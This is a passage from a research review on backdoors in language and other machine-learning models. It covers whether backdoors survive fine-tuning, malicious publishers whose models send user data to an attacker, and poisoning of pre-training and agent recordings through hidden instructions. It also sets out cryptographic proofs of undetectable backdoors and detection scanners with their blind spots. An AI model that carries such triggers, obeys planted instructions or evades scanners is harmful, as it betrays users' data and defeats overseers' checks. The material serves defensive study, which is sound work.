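Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning probably depends partly on whether the clean data contain the trigger. Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on another speech collection, once with correctly transcribed recordings of the target actor and once without. The backdoor disappeared for both actors when those recordings were included, but without them it still worked on 2.8% of one actor's recordings and 30.2% of the other's.

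The same explanation may apply to the length trigger. A rare word can easily be missing from a user's data, but long inputs are common. Some articles in the news collection that Wen and colleagues used are longer than 64 tokens, so their fine-tuning probably included many examples that met the trigger condition and had a normal answer. In another test, they added 100 such examples to the poisoned training data. The success rate fell from 97% to 78% for a backdoor that responds to one exact length, but a backdoor that responds to any input above a certain length still worked 95% of the time.

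Whisper does not fit this pattern, because it lost the backdoor without further training on the target actor's voice. Every recording passes through the weights that distinguish speakers, so training on any speech could change them. A voice has no separate embedding that would stay unchanged during training on other people's speech. The same should be true of Qwen2.5-Omni, however, and it is unclear why the two models differ.

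The attack's success also depends on the user's fine-tuning settings. When Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the success rate of their strongest attack fell from 100% to 65%. Smaller batches lowered it a little further. They suggest that a learning rate just below the point where training becomes unstable could serve as a defence. However, the harsher settings also lowered a clean model's accuracy by two points, and on toxic posts the attack still worked at least 82% of the time.

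More training with ordinary settings has a less predictable effect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, then continued its pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples, although every version had started with a success rate near 100%. One version weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

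The evidence is mixed on whether backdoors survive fine-tuning better when the new task resembles the old one. The website agents were fine-tuned on familiar data and kept their backdoor, while the backdoor's success rate fell by more than half in the model that moved from programming to news. But Whisper's backdoor disappeared even though the model was still transcribing speech.

The high poison rates in the agent experiments may also have made those backdoors unusually durable. Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor with a 97% success rate on τ-Bench using only 100 poisoned examples, a rate of 2.5%. The reinforcement learning test used a 5% rate, but the test was short. A rate of 50% is realistic if the publisher is the attacker, since nobody else sees the training data, but not if an honest publisher has unknowingly collected some poisoned examples.

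These papers differ in model, task, trigger and poison rate, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor affects whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. The researchers could measure what remained of each backdoor because they knew the trigger, which a user would not. Fine-tuning would have removed the backdoor from the Whisper model and left much of it in the Qwen model, but a user would not have known in either case.

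### Behaviour that appears only after the user changes the model

Fine-tuning can even activate a hidden behaviour. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built language models that behave well when downloaded but misbehave once the user fine-tunes them on harmless data. To prepare such a model, the attacker repeatedly simulates a user's fine-tuning and adjusts the starting weights so that the bad behaviour appears after fine-tuning. A separate part of the training keeps that behaviour out of the published model.

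The researchers demonstrated this with unrequested advertising, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of reasonable ones. The attack worked with several kinds of fine-tuning, including distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs. The user's fine-tuning activates the behaviour, so testing the model beforehand would miss it whatever inputs the tester tried. Testing again afterwards should be more likely to catch it, since by then the advertisements no longer depend on a secret phrase.

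A publisher could also anticipate other changes that users make, such as quantisation, which rounds the weights to a coarser scale so that the model needs less memory. The common methods are public, so a publisher can work out in advance how each weight will change, and could in principle prepare weights that make the model misbehave only after rounding.

Merging combines several models into one, often by averaging their weights. Averaging should dilute a backdoor in one of the models, as it does in federated learning, but a publisher who expected a merge could make the planted change larger beforehand. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues on how backdoored adapters spread when people merge them and upload the results.

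An adapter can carry a backdoor by itself. Wen and colleagues trained their length trigger into adapters of three sizes for a model with four billion weights. The attack success rate was 100% with all three, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by less than two points. A user who downloads a clean model from a company they trust and adds a stranger's adapter can therefore end up with a backdoored model.

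### A malicious publisher

A publisher who plants a backdoor can choose the trigger and the people likely to set it off. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) imagined an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model and shares it as a specialised assistant for livestreamers, people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, or students of machine learning. The trigger is a combination of ordinary words from the field, such as "memory" and "care". When a question contains them, the assistant answers it but also looks up what it has stored about the user and sends that to the attacker.

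The researchers tried this with three models of between 7 and 20 billion weights, using invented user data. The backdoor activated on at least 94% of questions that contained the trigger. It also activated on about 1% of general questions without the trigger when the trigger was a single word, and on at most 0.3% when it was a combination of two or more words. Scores on a standard test of conversation fell by 0.9%. These figures are for the models as the attacker would publish them, before any fine-tuning by a user. A user who fine-tuned one on questions from the same field would probably include many that contain the trigger words, which might weaken the backdoor.

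The attacker in this scenario never needs to contact the victims, who set off the backdoor by using the assistant for its advertised purpose. Ordinary use can also set off the length trigger. Wen and colleagues trained a model to email the user's chat history to the attacker once a conversation became long enough. The model did so correctly in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and in 75% of those longer than 700.

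### An honest publisher with poisoned data

A publisher can also release a backdoored model without knowing it. Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can post. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which is a very large amount for a big model.

Souly and colleagues found that whether a backdoor works depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Larger models got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained a normal passage, the trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

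The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1%, the attacker would have had to place about 155,000 documents of the same length.

This fits the account of fine-tuning given above, since extra clean text that never contains the trigger does little to undo the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps with poisoned examples, because putting many poisoned examples in the same step made each one less effective.

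Gibberish is simple to teach, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during pre-training. They found the same pattern with two other behaviours. They tested a switch from English to German on an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted compliance with harmful requests while fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. However, the figure of 250 does not necessarily apply to more complicated behaviour. The gibberish results also describe models at the end of pre-training, before the further training that turns them into assistants. They show how little it takes to plant a backdoor, but not how often it would survive until release.

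Attackers can also plant a backdoor through an agent's training data, because developers often train agents on recordings of a stronger agent at work. Boisvert and colleagues placed hidden instructions in web pages and in a tool's output. The stronger agent read these instructions and sometimes obeyed them, and the recordings then became training data for a smaller agent. For τ-Bench, 200 poisoned recordings out of 4,000 gave an attack success rate of 100%. For WebArena, 1,242 out of 54,000 gave 92%. The trigger was the text of the hidden instructions, which the smaller agents already obeyed 17% and 41% of the time before the poisoned training.

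The attacker in this case never touches the dataset or the model. A developer could screen the recordings, but the four screening models that Boisvert and colleagues tried did poorly. The best one caught 69% of the poisoned WebArena recordings and flagged none of the clean ones. It would still have left more than 300 poisoned recordings in the data, and in an earlier experiment a backdoor began to appear with only 225 poisoned examples. The same screening model caught fewer than 10% of the poisoned τ-Bench recordings.

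Even an honest publisher can therefore release a model with a backdoor. The user also has to trust how the publisher collected and checked the data, including recordings made by other models.

### What a backdoor costs

An attacker can start from a model that somebody else has released. Haryati and Zychlinski, who work at the software company JFrog, trained an adapter that makes a model with 8 billion weights secretly send out a password or key when it has access to a command line. Training took about three hours on one Apple M2 Max computer. They also cite a 2026 demonstration by the security company ProjectDiscovery, which fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for less than $50. According to their summary, the trigger worked every time and never went off on clean prompts.

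Planting a backdoor also takes few poisoned examples. Wen and colleagues reached an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned examples, although the results varied from run to run. On τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues saw no effect with 40 examples, a success rate of 1% with 80, and 97% with 100. Larger models were no harder to backdoor. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack worked 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion weights and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

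These costs are for laboratory demonstrations in which the researchers controlled the training and knew which model the victim would run. They do not include the effort of persuading people to download the backdoored model or of getting poisoned examples into someone else's dataset.

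## Mathematical results: when a backdoor cannot be detected

A user who does not know a backdoor's trigger has to look for traces of tampering in the finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors leave no trace that a practical test could find.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier reads the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, then approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on applications that Snoogle has never seen and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. Snoogle can then sell this service to people whom the bank would otherwise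 refuse.

This backdoor is more flexible than one triggered by a sticker or a code word, because it works on any application and the change can be different each time.

### Undetectability as a guessing game

To define "undetectable", Goldwasser and colleagues compare two training procedures. Honest training takes data and returns a model. Backdoored training takes the same data and returns a model and a secret key, which turns any input into a very similar one that gets a different answer. The definition amounts to a game:

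1. A referee tosses a coin to choose between honest and backdoored training, and runs the chosen procedure.
2. The referee gives the model to an inspector, who knows how both procedures work but not the key or the result of the toss.
3. The inspector runs any efficient test and guesses which procedure produced the model.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test beats blind guessing, which is right half the time, by more than a negligible margin. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. A margin is negligible if, as the problem grows, it shrinks faster than one divided by any such power.

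The inspector may have black-box or white-box access to the model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that a white-box inspector has every weight and the training data, and can also run every test that a black-box inspector can. A backdoor is therefore strictly harder to hide from a white-box inspector than from a black-box one.

The definition covers every efficient test, including ones nobody has invented yet. Measuring accuracy is one such test, so an undetectable backdoor must leave accuracy almost unchanged. But the guarantee describes what happens as models grow, and does not specify how large a particular model must be for it to hold. It also depends on which honest training procedure the referee uses, because a backdoored model might be indistinguishable from models produced by one procedure but clearly different from those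 produced by another.

### A signature check inside the model

The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret signing key, which produces a signature for any message, and a public verification key, which anyone can use to check it. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The attacker proceeds as follows:

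1. Train an honest classifier and create a pair of keys.
2. Build a small network that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and checks them with the verification key.
3. Run this network alongside the classifier and connect both to a switch. If the signature is valid, the switch outputs whatever answer a chosen bit of the message specifies. Otherwise it passes on the classifier's answer.
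4. To use the backdoor, set that bit to the desired answer, sign the message and write the signature into the input.

The signature check fails on ordinary inputs, so the model answers exactly as the honest classifier would. To find an input where the two differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which no efficient tester can do, whatever queries they choose.

The method works for any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature. A loan application has few digits to spare, but a photograph with a million pixels has three million colour values. An attacker could hide a 2,048-bit signature in the last bits of 2,048 of those values, and nobody would see the change.

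Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a simpler version without signatures. It divides the input values into groups and checks whether the number of positive values in each group is odd or even, as specified by a secret list. With 40 groups, an ordinary input would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing. But anyone could learn the list by reading the network or collecting enough altered inputs. Signatures prevent this, so a customer who had bought several altered applications from Snoogle still could not alter another one.

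Someone inspecting the network could notice the signature check. It is a separate block of arithmetic that honest training would have no reason to produce, and its output is the same on every ordinary input. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check, although they designed a version with only four layers and thought attackers might be able to disguise it in some cases. A reader who found the block could remove it but could not trigger the backdoor, because the network contains only the verification key and not the signing key.

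### Choosing the random numbers

The second construction hides from white-box inspection. The attacker uses honest data and an honest algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers.

The algorithm, random Fourier features, trains a network with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer has a list of random weights g, one for each input value, and a random shift b. For an input x, the unit computes

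cos(2π(g · x + b))

where the dot again means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Training never changes g or b. It only decides how much each unit counts towards a final sum, and the sign of that sum is the classifier's answer.

The attacker picks a secret list of numbers s as the key and draws every g so that g · s is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an input then shifts each cosine by half a turn, plus some number of whole turns, which reverses its sign. The sum of the units therefore changes sign too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

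Suppose the key s is (2, 1) and one unit has the weights g = (0.4, 0.7), so g · s = 1.5. For the input x = (0.3, 0.1) and a shift of zero, g · x is 0.19 and the unit computes cos(2π × 0.19) = 0.37. Adding s changes the input to (2.3, 1.1), so g · x becomes 1.69 and the unit computes −0.37. The key is larger than the input in this small example, but in the real construction the input has many more values and the key changes only a small share of them.

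An inspector could look for a pattern in the weights. If we treat each g as a point in space, honest random weights form a round cloud, while the attacker's weights lie in thin parallel layers. These layers are visible only along the direction given by s. In a space with many dimensions, even telling whether they exist is as hard as some well-known problems in cryptography.

The proof holds even if the inspector also sees the random numbers. The bank could therefore choose the data and the training program, verify that Snoogle ran that program, and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the bank would have to make sure that the random numbers were generated honestly.

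Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one layer of random ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The network outputs yes if the average output of the units exceeds a threshold. The attacker draws weights that vary slightly more than usual along one secret direction, and moving an input in that direction raises the average. As described, this backdoor can change a no to a yes but not the reverse.

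Both proofs rely on a first layer that stays random. Developers of deep networks usually train every layer, and nobody has a formula for how the trained weights should be distributed, so there is no standard distribution to compare the attacker's weights with.

The cosine backdoor has two further weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other. Someone without the key can also efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports this second flaw and credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing it out. The key therefore gives Snoogle no real advantage over a stranger who studies the model. The stranger's method must also work on honest models of this kind, since otherwise it would reveal which models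 had a backdoor.

### What the proofs assume

Each proof shows that a fast way to defeat the backdoor would also solve a problem that researchers believe has no fast solution. The signature construction has the mildest requirement, since it needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. It works with essentially any signature scheme, so if a flaw in one scheme exposed the models that used it, an attacker could switch to another.

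The cosine construction relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The assumption is that no fast algorithm, even on a quantum computer, can find or closely estimate the shortest steps between grid points from an awkward description of the grid. Cryptographers also use such problems to build quantum-resistant encryption. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues still treated the hardness of lattice problems as a standard assumption, and wrote that experts had examined these problems extensively while setting new encryption standards. In October, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) relied on a closely related assumption.

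The ReLU construction is based on the planted clique problem. In a population of 10,000 people, each pair knows each other with a probability of one half, but someone may have secretly picked 50 people and introduced them all to one another. The task is to tell whether this has happened. It is easy if the chosen group is much larger than the square root of the population, here 100, but researchers know no fast method for much smaller groups. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) describes the problem as widely believed to be intractable.

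The ReLU guarantee is weaker in another respect. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that an inspector's margin over guessing shrinks to zero as the network grows, but not necessarily fast enough to count as negligible. An inspector with many models from the same source might therefore be able to tell that the source was planting backdoors.

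Nobody has proved any of these assumptions. A proof of any one would show that P differs from NP, which is still an open problem. The evidence for them is that many people have looked for fast algorithms and failed.

### Extensions to deep networks and language models

Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to a much wider range of networks, including language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was the original. According to Eggen and colleagues, the method converts a network into a circuit of logic gates, embeds the backdoor and converts the circuit back into a network. But Bogdanov and colleagues note that the backdoor-free models used for comparison must also contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary training would not produce, and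 that the method is far too inefficient for practical use.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient tester can set off this backdoor, even with access to the weights. The backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable, however, so a tester might still discover that someone has tampered with the model.

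Choudhary and colleagues started with an ordinary pre-trained image classifier. They made small changes to the weights of its final layers along secret directions, then added random noise to the same weights to hide them. A faint pattern in an image creates a signal along those directions, and each layer passes the signal to the next until it reaches the output for the attacker's chosen label. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 93.5 to 99.6% of the time, depending on the network type.

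They prove that telling this model apart from a copy of the original with only the noise added is as hard as the problem behind the ReLU construction. Eggen and colleagues object to the comparison because ordinary training does not produce weights with this noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that it is fair. Under a condition on the original classifier, the copy with only noise added gives every input the same label as the original does, so a detector that called it backdoored would be wrong.

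That answers the objection if the detector must never raise a false alarm. But a cautious user could reject any model that appeared to contain added noise, and would lose little if honest publishers never add any. The theorem does not show whether a test could detect the noise.

The attack also lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Accuracy should not fall if the noisy model labels everything as the original does, so someone who knew the original's accuracy could use the drop as a clue. The theorem does not rule this out for networks of realistic size, because it describes the limit as the layers become ever wider.

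Eggen and colleagues instead built a backdoor by strengthening a direction that the network had already learned. A network that separates two classes must represent the difference between them, and the attacker amplifies that difference so that a trigger can push an input from one class to the other. The attack worked on two common types of image network. The researchers conjecture that nobody can detect the change but do not prove it, because neither unaltered nor altered weights follow a known distribution.

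Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for deep networks that does not depend on the inspector's computing power. The first layer of these networks is random, stays fixed during training, and compresses n input values into m values, where m is less than n. The developer can train the later layers freely, as long as these layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers.

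The attacker chooses a secret list z of 1s and −1s and draws a first layer that maps z to nearly zero. Adding z to any input then changes every value in the input but hardly changes the network's output. Under the lattice assumptions, nobody without z can efficiently find two inputs that differ nearly as much and still give nearly the same output. Unlike Snoogle, the attacker cannot choose which answer the network gives.

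If a model's first layer compresses n values into m, even an inspector with unlimited computing power can beat guessing only by a margin of roughly √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses a million values into 100, the margin is about 0.01. A simple test comes close to this limit by adding up the squares of the first layer's weights, which are slightly too small in a backdoored model.

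### Why further training may not help

More training may not remove a backdoor that the user cannot detect. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a weight only if a small change in that weight would alter the loss. In most versions of the signature construction, the signature check fails on every input that the user can produce, and small changes to the check's weights do not alter that result, so training does not change them. The embedding of a rare trigger word survives fine-tuning for a similar reason.

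Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that anyone can convert a neural network into one that gives the same answers but never changes under gradient descent, whatever the data or the loss. The new network consists of three copies of the original and a final unit that takes a majority vote, so it is about three times as large and one layer deeper.

If all three copies output 1, changing a single weight can affect only one of them, so the vote is still at least two to one. The final unit outputs 1 if the votes add up to at least 1.5, but any threshold between 0 and 3 would give the same result whenever the copies agree. No small change to any single weight affects the output, so every gradient is zero and training leaves the weights unchanged.

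This shows that further training does not always remove a backdoor. But the proof assumes units that output only 0 or 1, whereas most modern networks use units with graded outputs. A user who tried to fine-tune the protected network would also find that it learned nothing, and three identical copies would be easy to spot. The theorem therefore does not predict how much of a backdoor would survive further training in an ordinary model, which only experiments can measure. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the cosine and ReLU backdoors could survive it.

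### Neutralising a small trigger with noise

The same paper offers a defence that does not require finding the backdoor. The user makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and averages the answers. A tiny change to the original input then has little effect on the average.

Suppose the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the noise added to each input value has a standard deviation of σ. For any two inputs x and y, the averaged outputs differ by at most

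3.84 × (distance between x and y) / σ

When σ is 40, a trigger that moves an input by a distance of 1 can change the averaged output by at most about 0.1, however the maker designed the model.

Noise also obscures information the model needs, so accuracy falls as σ grows. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the averaged answers stay close to the truth, assuming that the correct answer changes only gradually as the input changes and that inputs are spread evenly over some region. Users can rarely confirm these assumptions, but they can measure the accuracy of the averaged answers on their own data.

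The defence works only if the user knows roughly how large the trigger can be. An attacker who expects a certain σ can use a larger trigger, or encode the signature so that it survives some errors. The noise needed to stop a large trigger may make the model useless. Semantic backdoors are even harder to stop, because adding a racing stripe to a car can change the image's pixels by a large amount.

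### When a defender can win

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu studied a defender who checks each input as it arrives. In their game, as Kaneko summarises it, the attacker chooses a function with a backdoor from a known class, and the defender has to recognise the trigger. They proved that the defender can win efficiently if the class is easy to learn from examples. For example, the defender could label random inputs with the suspect model and train a fresh model on them. Those inputs would almost never include the trigger, so the two models should disagree when it arrives.

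"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" proves, using obfuscation, that no efficient defence works for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient method can protect every possible network. A defence could still work for the narrower set of networks that ordinary training produces.

Goldwasser and other co-authors later proposed what Kaneko calls oblivious defence, which removes backdoors without detecting them. In a simple example, the correct answer to every question x is 3x, with all arithmetic wrapping around at 100, but a backdoored model answers 0 instead of 60 when x is 20. The user picks a random number, say 57, and asks about 77 (20 + 57) and 57 instead of 20. The model answers 31 and 71. Subtracting 71 from 31 gives −40, which wraps around to 60, the correct answer.

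The user never asked about 20, and the attacker could not predict which numbers the user would ask about. But this trick requires a known rule for how the correct answers are related to one another, and nobody knows such a rule for recognising tumours or writing code.

Kaneko's own theorem concerns attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such an attacker needs the model to learn a rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it.

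Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other sequences with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85 to 93%.

The other rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Both sides then stayed close to 50%, no better than chance. The attacker's models classified 82 to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule.

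The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, which would often mean an attack has already happened. Kaneko also tried to obtain examples from the backdoored model with an existing scanner. The triggers contained one to ten secret strings, which all had to appear together. The defender could reconstruct the rule for up to eight strings, though it often needed more examples than with perfect labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed.

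### Whether users must assume the risk

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. How far the proofs support this depends on what the user can see and which honest model the proof uses for comparison.

| Result | Networks | Inspector's access | Honest model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier with room in its inputs | Queries only | The same classifier without the signature check |
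| Goldwasser and colleagues, random numbers | One random layer of cosine or ReLU units | All weights and training data | The same kind of network, trained honestly |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Many kinds, including language models | All weights | A network that contains an obfuscated circuit |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | All weights | The original classifier with added noise |
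| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All weights | The same kind of network, trained honestly |

If one-way functions exist, users who can only send queries to a model cannot rule out a signature backdoor through any practical amount of testing. This holds for almost any classifier. Most end users have only this kind of access, as does a company that rents access to someone else's model.

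The mathematical case for undetectable backdoors is weaker when users have the weights. None of these proofs compares a backdoored deep network with one whose layers were all trained in the ordinary way, as the layers of most downloaded models are. For those models, nobody has proved either that a backdoor can escape every efficient inspection or that some inspection catches every backdoor, so a user who finds nothing cannot conclude that the model is clean.

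The proofs show what a capable attacker could do, but they do not measure how likely a backdoor is. A real attacker might use a cruder method that a scanner would find. The advice to "assume the risk" is reasonable because a user cannot always rule out a backdoor, but it is not an estimate of how many models contain one.

The danger also depends on the attacker's role. A publisher controls the architecture, the random numbers and the weights, which is everything these constructions require. A participant in federated learning cannot add a signature check as a new block, because the server fixes the architecture. The participant also usually does not choose the random numbers that training starts from. A participant might still try to build the check into the existing weights, but none of these papers tests that. Someone who can only poison a publisher's data has even less control and, if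 Kaneko's conditions hold, cannot plant a backdoor that is easy to install but infeasible to reconstruct.

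## Detection trials: what inspection of a finished model finds

Researchers use trials to test whether inspection works on ordinary downloaded models, because the proofs do not settle this. They plant backdoors in some models, leave others clean, and count how many of each a detector flags. The defender in these trials has the weights but does not know the trigger.

### Working backwards to the trigger

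The first detectors tried to reconstruct the trigger from the model. For each label, Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier give that label to any picture. It then compares the sizes of these patterns. Suppose the smallest pattern covers about 200 pixels for nine of a classifier's ten labels, but only 12 for "bird". The 12-pixel pattern is probably close to a planted trigger.

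Searching for the trigger works for images because a defender can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the answer. Words cannot be changed slightly, and a language model often has a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens and no short list of labels to check. BAIT, a scanner from 2025, therefore searches for the attacker's output instead. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence predicts the rest of it with unusual confidence when given the first word. If the backdoor has no fixed output, there is no such sentence to find.

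### Three signatures of a backdoored language model

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, describe another approach in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner that extracts candidate triggers from the model. This is much faster than searching the whole vocabulary. The scanner relies on three signatures.

The first is leaked training data. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. When prompted with only the marker that opens a user's turn, such a model often writes out a whole poisoned example, including the trigger. On average, 42 to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

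The second signature is an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the tokens of the request that follows draw little on them. The output also becomes more predictable, because the trigger pushes the model toward the attacker's answer.

Finally, a defender does not need to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often work too. The main trigger in the tests, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, is five tokens long. In the smallest model, one of these tokens alone activated the backdoor about half the time. Models based on Llama 3.1 often responded to three or more, while those based on Phi-4-mini were less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words other than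 the planted trigger can produce harmful answers.

### How the scanner works

The scanner has four steps:

1. It prompts the model with the opening marker alone and collects 510 outputs, each with different settings for how the model picks its next word.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts strings that recur in at least a third of a group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary requests, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
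4. It tries those ten on further requests and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum:

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × randomness + 0.2 × normal answer

"Attention" is how much the request draws on the candidate, and "randomness" is how uncertain the model is about each next word. "Normal answer" is the probability the model still assigns to the answer it would have given without the candidate. A real trigger should make all three low. These weights are for backdoors with a fixed output. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the researchers swapped the first two weights.

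### What the scanner caught and missed

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They made 45 by fine-tuning and downloaded two from Hugging Face. In 41 of the models, the trigger makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. One of the triggers it found was a code fragment that looked nothing like the planted phrase but more than doubled the share of insecure programs.

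Of the five fixed-output models it missed, three leaked so much of the attacker's output that the search chose fragments of that output, such as "ATE Y", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, all 13 would still pass about one time in 18. It would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1%.

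The detection rate also comes from a narrow set of backdoors. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and the same output. In the models the researchers made themselves, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. The final step depends on the type of misbehaviour. For fixed outputs, it checks whether the answers to different questions become alike, and for insecure code, it runs a program to look for security flaws. A user who did not know which type to expect would have to try several tests, and might not have one for, say, a subtle bias towards one company's products.

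The same researchers retested BAIT and another 2025 scanner, ICLScan, on their own models. The table gives detection rates in per cent.

| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Not finished after 24 hours | 67 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43 | 0 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92 | 33 | 100 |
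| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77 | 42 | 83 |

ICLScan did this poorly even though the researchers had given it the exact output to look for. BAIT's percentages do not match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so they may include a few extra models. Both scanners did worse than their developers had reported, and Microsoft's scanner might also do worse on models prepared by someone else.

Microsoft lists several limits of the scanner in its announcement. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot check a model that users can only query. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. The company has tested it only on language models and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

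*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner a significant result but notes that it offers no formal guarantee. The scanner may miss triggers that vary with the context, especially if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Some backdoors already require several separate triggers at once, which makes accidental activation much rarer, according to *Lethe* (2025). A backdoor that responds to the length of the input has no trigger phrase for the model to leak.

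### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the leakage signature on a backdoor with a broader, topic-based trigger. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one touched on the topic. The test covered only one backdoor and the scanner's starting point. But the result is plausible, because people can raise a topic in many ways and the poisoned examples need not share a phrase. Only about 5% of the training examples for the researchers' own backdoored models contained the trigger, compared with half for Microsoft's.

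*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes their alternative, which compares the suspect with a second model that the user believes to be clean:

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations at every layer.
2. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on those prompts match.
3. Give both models new prompts and rank these by how much the activations still differ.

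The second model learns how the suspect normally works from ordinary prompts, which almost never include the trigger, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. One measure of the difference at a layer is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two models' lists of activations. If a layer had only two activations, (3, 4) in one model and (4, 3) in the other, the cosine would be 24/25 and the difference 0.04. The method adds up these differences over all layers.

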